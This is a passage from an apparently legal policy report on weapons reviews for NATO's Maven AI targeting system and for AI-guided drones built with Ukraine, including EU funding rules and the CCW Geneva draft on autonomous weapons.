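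Each state has to do its own review, so one by the United States or another ally would not fill the gap. But SHAPE's legal advisers could prepare a common file with the test results, known errors and approved uses of each model, as GIGO could for the fighter, so that thirty governments would not have to ask Palantir separately for the same documents. The file would help smaller members in particular. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) described the review procedures of nine countries, seven of which are now in NATO: Belgium, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Other members may have procedures they have not disclosed, but some probably have few people who could assess a machine-learning system.

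Allies could also tell each other when they reviewed Maven and what standards they applied, even if they kept the results secret. Goussac and Liivoja think this sort of openness about process can build confidence between states.

Germany's practice for cyber operations, which Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano describe in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), may be a useful model for the rest of the work. German lawyers review cyber tools while commanders plan the operation that will use them, and combine the review with the duty to take precautions in attack. For Maven, this would mean a general review of each targeting function, followed by a shorter check for each operation. In that check, lawyers could ask whether the models were trained on data from similar terrain and how many targets the staff could properly examine in a day, which a general review at the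 time of purchase could not determine.

### How coalition rules of engagement work

For each operation, NATO's commanders propose rules of engagement from a standard catalogue. The North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, approves them by consensus, so a single government can block a rule. Lower-level commanders may tighten the approved rules but not loosen them.

Even after the Council approves the rules, a country can decline to do some of what they allow. Members lend NATO control of their units for particular tasks but never hand over full command. A government can therefore impose a national caveat, such as barring its aircraft from striking at night or outside a certain area. It is supposed to tell NATO, so that planners do not assign its forces a task they must refuse. A country whose own policy is looser than NATO's must follow NATO's rules while its forces are under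 NATO control.

In air operations, a country often has a representative at the headquarters who can refuse a mission for its aircraft. Officers call this person the "red card holder". If the holder refuses, the target may still be attacked, because the headquarters can offer the mission to another ally.

Caveats can cover information as well as weapons. In 2007 Germany sent Tornado reconnaissance jets to support NATO in Afghanistan, under a mandate that restricted sharing their pictures with the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation there. A system like Maven makes such limits harder to maintain because it is designed to combine everyone's data.

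Software could also make some national caveats easier to respect. Maven could store each country's limits and never offer a night mission to an air force that flies only by day. But many limits depend on judgement, such as a rule that pilots may attack only if they have no reasonable doubt about the target. Software cannot check compliance with such a rule automatically.

### Following one target through a headquarters

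Suppose NATO is at war, and its rules allow attacks on ammunition depots. A Norwegian drone films lorries unloading crates at a warehouse beside a railway. An American company's model ranks the warehouse as a target, an American general approves the strike, and Spanish jets carry it out. The national rules in this example are invented.

Norway has released the video so that NATO can protect its own troops. Anyone who wants to use it to plan an attack must ask Norway first. Maven stores the video with a label that records this limit. It then combines the video with a phone intercept to create a new entry, "probable ammunition depot". If the software does not copy the label to the new entry, nobody at the headquarters will know they have to ask Norway.

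The model compares 60 possible depots and ranks the warehouse fourth, with a score of 87 out of 100. It is reasonable to read that score as an 87 per cent chance that the warehouse is a depot only if someone has checked that about 87 of every 100 sites with that score were depots. The rank is even weaker evidence, because some site will be fourth even if only three of the 60 are depots.

The score also depends on three steps. The software had to recognise the crates, match the intercept to the right building and judge what the two meant together. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 86 per cent of the time. The ICRC warns that errors can compound in this way when several systems feed into one decision.

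The American general's rules require two independent sources, a requirement like one Schmitt mentions from American practice. The screen appears to show two, the video and the model's assessment, but the model relied on the video, so they count as one. The intercept could be the second if an analyst listens to it and confirms that the speakers meant this warehouse. An analyst with 40 other targets waiting may be tempted to skip this check.

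The general approves the strike, which could kill an estimated two civilians. Spain requires its representative to see pictures less than an hour old and to call Madrid if the strike is likely to kill any civilians. The Norwegian video is three hours old. The representative can refuse or ask for a new drone flight, and the general cannot order Spain to go ahead. Even if Madrid agrees, the pilot must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the building is not a military target.

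The allies may also disagree about the law itself. Suppose the warehouse held oil for export, and the enemy paid for its war with the proceeds. The United States considers some such objects lawful targets because they sustain the enemy's war effort, but many of its allies do not. If Spain were among them, its representative would have to refuse however reliable the intelligence was. Better data in Maven would not resolve this, because the two governments would already agree on what the building was.

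If the strike goes ahead and kills 14 people, and the crates turn out to have contained food aid, each participant will need different records to establish whether it followed its own rules.

| Participant | What it has to establish | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Whether anyone used its video without consent | The original video, the label and a log of everyone who opened or copied it |
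| American company | Whether the model worked as specified | The model version, settings, inputs and complete ranking |
| American general and NATO staff | Whether they had two independent sources and a reasonable estimate of civilian harm | The rules in force, the legal advice, what the screen showed and how long each person looked at it |
| Spain | Whether its representative and pilot followed Spanish rules and took feasible precautions | The pictures they saw, the call to Madrid, the cockpit video and the damage assessment |

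None of the four would automatically have everything. Spain, for example, would have the cockpit video but not the ranking, and a Spanish prosecutor could not simply seize NATO's copy. The 1952 Paris Protocol makes the archives of allied headquarters inviolable unless the headquarters waives that protection. The company's records might be trade secrets or classified in the United States. Blanchard and Bruun expect this kind of difficulty because decision-support systems can make it hard to trace how an early output led to a later decision to use force.

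The participants would therefore have to agree before the operation to save and share the records. The model version is the easiest to lose. If the supplier replaces the model a week later and nobody keeps the old one, investigators cannot check whether the same video produces the same score.

NATO has already had a case in which one ally ordered a strike and another carried it out. In September 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan, Georg Klein, ordered two American jets to bomb fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed their criminal investigation in 2010, and in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) the European Court of Human Rights found the investigation adequate. Investigators had video from the jets and radio recordings of what the colonel and the pilots told each other. If software had first picked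 the tankers from a list of 60 possible targets, the investigators would also have needed to know why it chose them.

### Data standards and agreements on use

NATO has many Standardization Agreements (STANAGs), in which members agree to use a common standard. Some specify how equipment formats drone video or how aircraft exchange tracks over a data link. A member can accept a STANAG with reservations and is responsible for implementing it. If Norway and Spain both follow the video standard, a Spanish officer can open video from a Norwegian drone and see where and when it was taken.

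Spain's permission to attack what the video shows has to come from the operation's mandate, the rules of engagement and any conditions Norway attached to its data, not from the data standard. A technical agreement can support Norway's conditions by reserving a field for them. In the warehouse example, a standard could require every system to copy Norway's label to any entry derived from the video. But the standard would not determine the label's content, and Norway could still enforce its limit only by complaining or by withholding its next video.

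NATO also has a common targeting doctrine, which gives staff from different countries a shared procedure and vocabulary. The doctrine does more than a data format to prevent misunderstandings about who must approve what. It guides commanders but does not replace national law, so two officers from different countries can follow the same steps with the same software and lawfully reach different decisions.

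At Maven's launch as a fully capable system, NATO's assistant secretary general for digital matters, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, spoke of sharing data under "common standards, while respecting national sovereignty". Sharing data under common standards is largely an engineering task that Palantir and NCIA can complete, but respecting sovereignty depends on governments declaring their limits clearly enough for a person or software to apply them in the few minutes before a strike.

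### NATO's AI principles and testing

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles apply to AI that NATO or its members develop or consider using, so they cover Maven.

Two of the principles apply to the problems above. Reliability requires each AI application to have a well-defined use and to be tested for that use throughout its life. If staff chose targets with a tool that NATO had tested only for tracking, they would depart from this principle. Governability requires people to be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Switching off one model is fairly simple, but switching off a platform on which a whole headquarters depends is harder, because the staff would need another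 way to keep working.

The principles are a political commitment, not a treaty. They include no penalties, and a victim of an unlawful strike could not sue NATO for ignoring them. They can still become legally binding indirectly, if a member writes them into its own regulations or NCIA puts them into a contract. NATO has not published the Maven contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether Palantir had to prove that its system meets the principles.

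In 2022 NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help apply the principles. The board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and planned to finish it by the end of that year. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles and set the goal of an alliance-wide testing network. Neither NATO's announcement of the Maven purchase nor its account of the June 2026 milestone mentions certification under such a standard. The milestone account reports extensive testing over the previous year, including in exercises, but gives no results.

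Exercises can show whether the system runs, staff can use it and data arrive on time. Like the 2023 AUKUS trial, they reveal little about targeting errors unless the organisers include civilian objects. The ICRC points out that training data can lose their value soon after fighting begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Peacetime tests on Russian units may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model recognises the same units once they are hiding from it.

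Members also need to know what control a supplier keeps over its models after delivery. Palantir's Louis Mosley said in October 2026 that neither the company nor the American government could switch off NATO's Maven, according to Fox and Lion. That is reassuring about a sudden shutdown, but the system may still depend on its supplier for security fixes and new models. The American government regards a supplier's influence over its models as a danger. When the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer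 (2026), explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A federal court in California had earlier found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling concerns American procurement and does not bind NATO, but European members could apply the same reasoning to American suppliers. They could ask for models that run on NATO's own computers and change only when NATO installs a new version. A supplier would then be less able to interfere in an operation, but also less able to stop a use it considered unlawful, and the duty to prevent that use would rest with the allies.

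## Drones built with Ukraine: review and testing in wartime

Some of the drones that British and German factories now build for Ukraine steer themselves at a target in the last seconds of flight, whereas NATO staff can check Maven's suggestions before anyone fires. Ukrainian units may use a new design in combat within weeks. Ukraine must review these drones under Article 36 because it acquires and uses them. It is debatable whether Britain and Germany must also review them, since their own forces may never fly them.

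### Three projects and what their AI does

Octopus is an interceptor that destroys the Shahed-type attack drones Russia launches at Ukraine. It guides itself by image recognition in the final phase of flight, according to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*. RUSI says Britain started the project in close cooperation with the Ukrainians. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *British Government representatives were briefed on the latest version* presents the drone as the work of Ukraine's armed forces. *Ukraine*, a written answer to Parliament by the British minister Carns (2025), describes a Ukrainian design supported by British scientists and technicians. The difference matters legally because a larger British contribution to the design makes it harder to deny that Britain was developing a weapon.

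Ukraine owns the drone technology and licensed it to the UK Ministry of Defence in November 2025, its first licensing agreement for state-owned technology. Janes reported that British production began in January 2026. Britain aims to make thousands of the drones a month and send them to Ukraine.

Linza is a drone from the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics. Quantum Frontline Industries (QFI), a joint venture between Frontline Robotics and Germany's Quantum Systems, makes it in Germany. The Ukrainian government site Digital State lists strikes, reconnaissance, supply and minelaying among Linza's uses. Its documented AI is a "visual-inertial navigation module", described in Drones Magazin's *Ukrainian President Zelenskyy receives first Ukrainian drone manufactured in Germany*. Such a module estimates the drone's position from camera images and motion sensors, which helps when the enemy jams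 satellite signals.

Quantum Frontline Industries (QFI) completed its first batch of drones by April 2026, according to European Security & Defence's *Quantum Frontline Industries sends first batch of drones to Ukraine* (2026). By November it had nearly fulfilled its first contract, for 10,000 drones, and planned to increase capacity fivefold in 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Ukrainian drone engineering meets German manufacturing as QFI ramps up production* (2026).

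The third project is a partnership between the software company Auterion and Airlogix, a Ukrainian drone maker. Janes reported that they would build Ukrainian aircraft in Germany with Auterion's AI guidance and navigation software. *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Auterion now plans another German factory with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall.

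Ukraine's forces are the users in all three projects.

| | Octopus | Linza 3.0 | Auterion-Airlogix drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Ukraine, with British support | Frontline Robotics | Ukrainian aircraft, Auterion software |
| Training of the AI | Trainer not public | Trainer not public | Auterion supplies the software; training data not public |
| Manufacture | Britain and Ukraine | QFI, in Germany | The joint venture, in Germany |
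| Purchase or supply | Britain supplies its output to Ukraine | Ukraine's National Guard placed the follow-on order | Ukraine requested thousands; Germany's defence ministry coordinates delivery |
| AI function | Steering to an airborne target | Navigation | Guidance and navigation |

hartpunkt's *Ukraine* (2026) reports the National Guard's order. Linza's AI is the least troubling of the three, since Buchan does not count AI used only for navigation as a means of warfare. But the armed drone as a whole is still a weapon that someone has to review.

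### Must a state review a weapon that it builds only for export?

Article 36 joins its four triggers (study, development, acquisition and adoption) with "or". It refers to the weapon's "employment" but does not specify who would employ it.

On a broad reading, developing a weapon is therefore enough to trigger the duty to review it, so a state that helps design a guidance system must review it even if every copy goes abroad. This reading fits the article's purpose, which is to catch an unlawful design while engineers can still change it, and civilians benefit from that whichever army receives the weapon.

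On a narrow reading, "study" and "development" are early stages of a programme to equip the state's own forces. The state reviews a weapon against the rules that bind it, which makes most sense if it expects to use the weapon itself. The reviewer must also consider the weapon's normal and expected use, and a British lawyer may not know how Ukrainian crews plan to fly a drone. The state using the weapon must do its own review anyway, and the exporting state can refuse an export licence.

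The broad reading is closer to the words of the treaty. Licensing is a weak substitute because officials mainly assess the recipient's likely conduct, which doesn't show whether the software confuses a bus with a troop carrier. The objection about expected use is more serious, but in a close partnership the builder often knows a lot about tactics. The builder could also limit its review to questions it can answer, such as whether the drone reliably attacks the target its operator chose.

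Even on the broad reading, Germany has a good case that it did not have to review the Linza drone, because a Ukrainian firm developed it and manufacture is not one of the four triggers for review. The argument that a state must review technology when it sponsors the firm investigating it would count against Germany only if Germany had paid for design work.

Britain's position on Octopus is weaker because British scientists and technicians supported the design. In UK Defence Journal's *UK to start building Octopus interceptor drones for Ukraine*, Carns promised that Britain would "develop this further" before mass-producing it. In *Ukraine*, another written answer, Pollard (2026) referred to working with Ukraine to "rapidly optimise" the design. These statements are not legal admissions. If the optimising meant changing the casing to speed up assembly, it was ordinary production engineering,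 but if it included the guidance software, it would naturally be called "development".

Buying a weapon can trigger Article 36 on a different ground, because the buyer acquires the weapon and the article has no exception for gifts. Britain has bought other interceptors and given them to Ukraine, according to Carns. Germany would be in the same position if its defence ministry bought the Auterion-Airlogix drones as well as coordinating their delivery.

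This will matter more for the medium- and long-range strike drones that Britain agreed in November 2026 to fund and help produce. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Deep-Strike Drones to Be Manufactured in the UK* (2026) mentions no AI in them, but drones of this kind attack targets on the ground. Civilians near those targets face the same risk whether Britain buys the drones and donates them or gives Ukraine the money to buy them. Britain has acquired the drones in the first case, but it can argue that it has not if Ukraine signs the contract.

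Practice offers little guidance. Britain and Germany both run their reviews inside their defence ministries, mainly when equipping their own forces, so they may never review a drone that only Ukraine will fly. Neither government appears to have published a position on weapons built solely for export. When an MP asked for "the full scope of Project Octopus", Pollard described production in Britain followed by "testing and operational deployment" in Ukraine, and did not mention a legal review. The MP had not asked about one, so the omission is only weak evidence that Britain did not carry one out.

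A second review could reach a different conclusion from Ukraine's because the partners have different treaty obligations. Linza, for example, has a minelaying role. Germany belongs to the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines and forbids its members to help anyone use them. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention's operation, although other members dispute that it can do so during a war. A Ukrainian reviewer might therefore clear Linza to lay any mine, while a German reviewer would have to exclude anti-personnel mines.

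### Ukraine's own duty and its fast approvals

Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, and the war does not suspend its duty to review new weapons. It is less clear who carries out the reviews.

Products usually enter regular supply through codification, in which the defence ministry registers them as items that the forces can order. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of military equipment samples* lists five documents for manufacturers to submit: a description of the product, a test programme, a test report with evidence for each declared characteristic, draft technical conditions, and information about the design documentation. None of these is a legal review. The ministry's lawyers may do one separately and keep it secret, as many states do. But a manufacturer could satisfy the published requirements without explaining how its software treats civilian vehicles.

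In April 2026, Resolution 489 opened a faster route for getting new products to combat units. Until then, products had reached units without control because there was no proper legal procedure, according to *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026), published by Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the law firm Asters, explains that the ministry can now buy a limited quantity of a new product, codified or not, and give it to selected units for "experimental combat use". The units' experience then goes into a report on whether the product performs as its maker declared, solves the problem the forces had, and deserves wider use.

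In June the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine also created a procedure for a state innovation fund to test foreign technologies (*ЗМІНИ, що вносяться до постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*, 2026).

Article 36 requires the legal review to come before experimental combat use. A trial at the front is an attack on real people, and nearby civilians have the same protection as in any other attack. The review need not take long, because the ministry already collects a product's characteristics, proposed tactics and earlier test results before buying it, which is much of what a lawyer would ask for first. The lawyer could then set limits on the trial, such as holding it on a stretch of the front that civilians have left and having an operator confirm every target.

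Resolution 489 could make later checks harder because it bars officials from demanding documents for codification beyond those the procedure lists. This protects small manufacturers from extra paperwork, but a reviewer who wants a model's failure records may have to get them through the purchase contract.

### What testing in combat can show

Feedback from the front changes designs quickly. Frontline Robotics modified Linza after hearing from more than 60 Ukrainian units, according to Defense Update (2026). Linza 3.0 carries up to 4 kilograms over 15 kilometres, up from 2 kilograms over 10 in the previous version. It can therefore carry twice the explosive, which could justify a new review even if the software stayed the same. Octopus gets a design update every six weeks.

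Combat tests a drone against real jamming, smoke and bad weather, with tired operators and an enemy who adapts. RUSI describes how Russian attack drones first climbed above the range of Ukrainian machine guns, then returned to low altitude after interceptors appeared. Background clutter makes low-flying targets harder to intercept. Russia is also experimenting with jet-powered drones that may pass before an interceptor can climb high enough. A high success rate may therefore be a poor guide to performance a few months later.

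Few performance figures have been published. In a statement quoted by Unmanned Airspace, the British government called Octopus "highly effective" and said it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the drones it destroys, but gave no hit rate. RUSI judges that image recognition significantly improves the chance of a hit, but it also gives no figure.

The most specific figure is for different software, an AI tool in Ukraine's DELTA battle-management system that searches more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that the tool detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. Calculating that share requires a count of the targets the tool missed, but the ministry does not explain how they were counted, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The figure also does not measure how accurately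 a drone steers itself into a target.

Harm to civilians is the hardest thing to measure in combat. It is relatively easy to measure for Octopus, which usually works over territory that Ukraine controls, so investigators can recover the wreckage and see where debris fell. But a strike drone explodes on the enemy's side of the front, and its camera stops transmitting on impact. Units can support their trial reports with video, log files, intercepted radio traffic and verified public information, but this evidence may prove that a vehicle burned without showing who was inside.

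Suppose crews using a recognition model attack 900 vehicles and later identify 600 of them, of which 594 were military and six civilian. It would be accurate to report that 99 per cent of the identified vehicles were military, but the status of the other 300 would be unknown. If they were all military, the true share of all 900 would be 99.3 per cent, and if they were all civilian, it would be 66 per cent. The real figure is probably much closer to the top of that range, but the trial cannot establish how close. The unidentified vehicles may also differ from the rest, since a lorry hit far behind the front is both harder to check and more likely to be civilian. Attacking another 900 vehicles would not solve the problem unless crews could identify a larger share of them.

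Cancelled attacks may be better evidence, because recordings of them can show cases in which the model proposed a target and a person recognised it as civilian. Armies could keep those recordings and use them in range trials, where engineers know what every object is and no drone carries a warhead.

### Permission to take the technology out of Ukraine

Octopus was ready for mass production at the start of 2025, and factory capacity was available from February. RUSI reports that legal and bureaucratic problems over intellectual property within the Ukrainian government delayed production until autumn, while Russia carried out severe drone attacks over the summer. It adds that solving those problems may help later joint projects move faster.

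Ukraine has since introduced a general procedure for licensing state-owned military technology to Ukrainian and foreign firms, which took effect on 2 July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2026) explains that a prospective licensee may inspect technical documents under a confidentiality agreement and make prototypes at its own expense. A foreign legal reviewer could use this stage to get answers before the firm commits to a licence. The licence can also let the firm grant sublicences, so a recognition model could end up with companies that the first reviewer never considered.

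Permission to use a technology does not include permission to export it. Resolution 875, approved on 1 July 2026, created a wartime procedure for exporting military and dual-use goods. Chambers' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies* describes a 30-day review, a permit fee of 20 to 30 per cent and "tacit consent", meaning that silence can count as agreement. According to CMS's *Ukraine* (2026), only certain countries are eligible, foreign customers must pass checks and guarantee how they will use the goods, and Ukraine can suspend or cancel a permit.

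The procedure covers military goods that Ukraine has codified or accepted into service. A successful combat trial can lead to codification, which makes export possible. Codification does not assure foreign buyers that a weapon is lawful, because none of the documents on the ministry's list would prove it.

Ukraine approved the transfer of the Auterion-Airlogix technology to Germany and production there. Germany must then approve the export of the finished drones back to Ukraine. If a design changed every six weeks and each version needed its own 30-day Ukrainian review, the review could take up more than two-thirds of the time before the next version. Officials will be tempted to approve a whole family of drones at once, much as the Dutch general licence covered every shipment of F-35 parts.

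### Training AI on Ukraine's battlefield footage

Ukraine also lets partners train AI models on its combat data. Its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and airborne targets such as Shahed drones. Resolution 310, adopted in March 2026, opened this training to private firms and foreign defence authorities.

Partners can train and test models on the platform but cannot copy or extract the footage. According to Asters, a company applies by letter, and the ministry has 30 days to examine the application. Firms with ties to Russia or under sanctions do not qualify. The access agreement must specify where and for how long the firm may use the software and whether subcontractors may take part, and it must cover confidentiality, monitoring and liability. A foreign defence ministry needs a treaty or an access agreement,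 and Ukraine excludes several groups of countries, including those under EU restrictions on military transfers.

The Ukrainian ministry describes two common uses for the resulting models. In one, an operator chooses a target and the drone corrects its own path at the end of the flight. In the other, the drone enters an area, finds a target by itself and acts according to "mission logic". If that action is an attack, the second drone is an autonomous weapon, even though both drones may use the same recognition model.

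Britain became the first foreign partner to secure access, in an agreement of 24 August 2026. The UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*, describes a first pilot project that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. The sensor is meant to protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors". The government suggests later uses at airports, prisons and railways, where the law on policing and privacy would govern the system rather than the law of war. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain is also considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Target identification would again raise the question of an Article 36 review.

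The compulsory terms that Asters lists do not include ownership of the trained model. Each agreement therefore has to settle who owns the weights, whether the partner may retrain or sell the model, and whether Ukraine receives the improved version. Resolution 310 treats models from the project as military goods, so the ministry needs export authorisation to send them abroad. The clause on territory also needs careful wording, because one that allowed use only in Britain might prevent a British unit in Estonia from using the model.

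A reviewer in a partner state may be unable to inspect the original footage, but can ask for tests on the platform, since Ukraine allows access for testing and quality assessment. Results from there may not carry over to another place, and this dataset creates some particular problems:

- Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, as do several NATO members. A partner must check whether the model only recognises the type of vehicle or also labels it hostile.
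- The published categories include infantry, but not civilians, medics, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The partner needs test images of all of them, because a model without separate categories may class them all as infantry.
- Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, so wartime footage is unlikely to contain many airliners. Anyone who wanted to use an interceptor trained on it near a working airport would have to test it against airliners, light aircraft, police helicopters and allied drones, at the same distances and through the same camera.

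## Two attempts at a common rule: the EU's funding ban and the Geneva talks

Britain, Germany and Ukraine can each apply a different test to a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself. Governments have made two attempts at a common rule. The European Union has a legally binding ban on funding certain autonomous weapons, but it applies only to the EU's own defence fund. In UN talks in Geneva, 128 states have agreed on a much broader text on legal reviews, testing and updates, but they have not decided whether any of it will become binding.

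### What the European Defence Fund will not pay for

The European Defence Fund gives grants for military research and development, with a budget of about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. It exists to promote joint work, so applicants must normally form a consortium of at least three organisations from three EU or associated countries. CMS notes that the fund reserves part of its annual budget for disruptive technologies, including AI.

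Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bars the European Defence Fund from supporting products or technologies that international law prohibits. It also bars grants for developing lethal autonomous weapons that offer no "possibility for meaningful human control" over how they choose and attack targets in "strikes against humans". In *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, Turek (2024) calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. That seems fair, but a member state can still develop the excluded weapons with its own money.

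The second exclusion is narrow, mainly because of the word "possibility". Suppose a drone can attack people by itself but has a switch that makes it wait for a person's approval. A consortium could argue that the fund may pay for it because meaningful control is possible, even if most buyers would leave the switch off. The regulation also does not define "meaningful", so the Commission would have to decide whether, for example, a three-second chance to veto an attack is enough.

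The words "strikes against humans" leave another gap. A drone that hunts tanks targets a vehicle, but there are usually people inside it. The regulation does not settle whether a strike on a crewed tank counts as a strike against humans. If only weapons that target people directly count, the exclusion would not cover the drone. This matters because most of the autonomous weapons that European firms might propose would be aimed at equipment.

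The funding ban also exempts early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. An interceptor like Octopus would hardly need the exemption, since it destroys uncrewed aircraft. The exemption matters more for something like a ship's gun that fires automatically at approaching crewed speedboats, but a navy could mount the same gun on a ship taking part in an attack.

Components are easier still to fund. A project to recognise vehicles in surveillance footage would probably be eligible because it does not develop a weapon. One of the firms could later use national or private money to put the resulting model into an autonomous drone, and the fund's exclusion would not apply to that work.

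The exclusion for prohibited weapons could grow, however. The preamble, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, makes eligibility "subject to developments in international law". If the Geneva talks led to a treaty banning some type of autonomous weapon, the Commission might have to stop funding that type even if the regulation were not amended.

### How a consortium passes the ethics checks

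Suppose a French drone maker, a Spanish sensor company and an Estonian software firm apply for a grant to develop a drone that recognises armoured vehicles. Under Article 7 of the regulation, they first assess the ethics of their own project. They would have to explain, for example, what the drone does without a person and where its training images come from.

The Commission screens the proposal with the help of independent experts before it signs a grant agreement. If the project raises serious or complex questions, the experts carry out a fuller assessment. The Commission must reject a proposal that is ethically unacceptable. It can approve others with conditions, which it writes into the grant agreement. For example, the three firms might have to build in a human approval step that no operator can switch off. They must also obtain any approvals that national rules require, such as from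 a data protection authority, before they start the sensitive work.

The standard is broad. IEU Monitoring summarises it as compliance with international, EU and national law and the ethical principles reflected in them, including privacy, security and physical integrity. But the experts apply it while the project is still a plan. The Estonian firm has not trained its model yet, so nobody can know how often it will mistake a bus for a troop carrier. The experts also depend heavily on what the firms choose to disclose.

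National ministries become more involved when a project reaches the prototype stage. At least two states must then intend to buy the product or use the technology, and the states backing the project agree on common technical specifications. The specifications can require a human approval step or a record of every target recommendation. A ministry that helps write them would also find it hard to deny that it is developing a weapon, one of the activities that trigger an Article 36 review.

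No refusal under the autonomous-weapons exclusion appears to be public. This is weak evidence that the rule has no effect, because firms have little reason to propose what it plainly forbids, and the Commission may have persuaded some applicants to change their designs. Outsiders cannot check the rule's effect, and members of the European Parliament and the European Ombudsman have criticised the lack of transparency. The Commission excluded no company from the 2021 call under the EU's general financial rules, but those rules mostly concern misconduct such as fraud. The European Court of Auditors examined the fund's smaller research forerunner in 2023 and was mainly concerned about time pressure and limited results.

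### Why states still need their own reviews

All 27 EU members are parties to Additional Protocol I, so each has its own duty to review a weapon developed with money from the fund. The Commission decides only whether a project may receive EU money. It does not know how the Polish or Portuguese army will use the drone, and its grant agreement may end years before either army buys one. A later software update, paid for under an ordinary support contract, would not go back to the ethics experts.

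The EU's AI Act does not set common testing standards for military AI. It requires documented training data, accuracy and human oversight for high-risk systems, but Article 2(3) excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The preamble gives two main reasons: national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and international law is a more suitable framework for AI systems used with lethal force. Under international law, however, each state conducts its own weapons reviews.

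The Act's military exclusion depends on how a system is used, regardless of who makes it. If the Estonian firm also sold its recognition software to the police, the Act would apply to the police version. If that use counted as high-risk, the firm would have to produce technical documentation that no EU rule requires for the army's version of the same model. A military reviewer could sensibly ask for that documentation. It would help answer questions about training data, but its test results would come from roads and car parks in peacetime.

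### What the Geneva draft asks of states

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a new protocol. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding.

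Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the talks and kept revising a single draft, the "rolling text". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, included several measures directly relevant to joint programmes.

| Subject | What states should do under the December 2025 draft | Effect on a joint programme |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Determine during study, development, acquisition or adoption whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use | Each partner reviews; nobody has to lead |
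| Modification | Review changes with a significant impact on targeting functions or expected effects | A retrained model can need a review even if the hardware is unchanged |
| Testing | Test and evaluate the weapon, including through realistic simulations | No common pass mark, and no duty to give partners the results |
| Information | Exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, within the limits of security and commercial secrecy | Covers how a state reviews weapons, but creates no right to code or failure records |

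The provision on modification is probably the most useful of these. It would settle part of the argument about when an update makes a weapon new, because the test is what changed in the weapon's targeting and effects. If AUKUS engineers retrained an autonomous weapon's recognition model during a flight, and the change significantly affected which vehicles it attacked, each state using the new version would have to review it. They could hardly do so before landing unless their reviewers had approved the retraining process and its automatic tests in advance. The draft would also have states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.

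The draft did not mention joint development. The closest provision was a paragraph under which states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully. This could have applied to a country that builds drones only for export, which Article 36 does not clearly cover. Germany would be an example in the case of Linza, if a version of that drone became autonomous.

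### What changed in the last week of drafting

On 3 September 2026 the chair told delegates that he had deleted that much-disputed paragraph, which Austria described as covering manufacturing and other issues (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, meeting transcript). Some delegations had objected to "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair thought that "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He suggested that the matter could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia said it would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up with someone else.

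This was a serious loss where several countries build a weapon together. The remaining measures mostly concern what a state does with its own weapons, so a supplier state could comply with them while paying little attention to what its firms build for others.

The wording on legal reviews seems to have become stronger in the same week. Under the December draft, states "should" conduct them. In a statement in a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey listed the legal-review paragraph among those that use "must". But Turkey accepted the word only as a reference to each state's existing duties, pointed out that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, and refused to treat the wording as proof of customary law. So "must" does little to resolve whether states outside the Protocol, including two NATO members, have to review their weapons. If anything, Turkey's statement is a small piece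 of new evidence against the view that Article 36 is custom.

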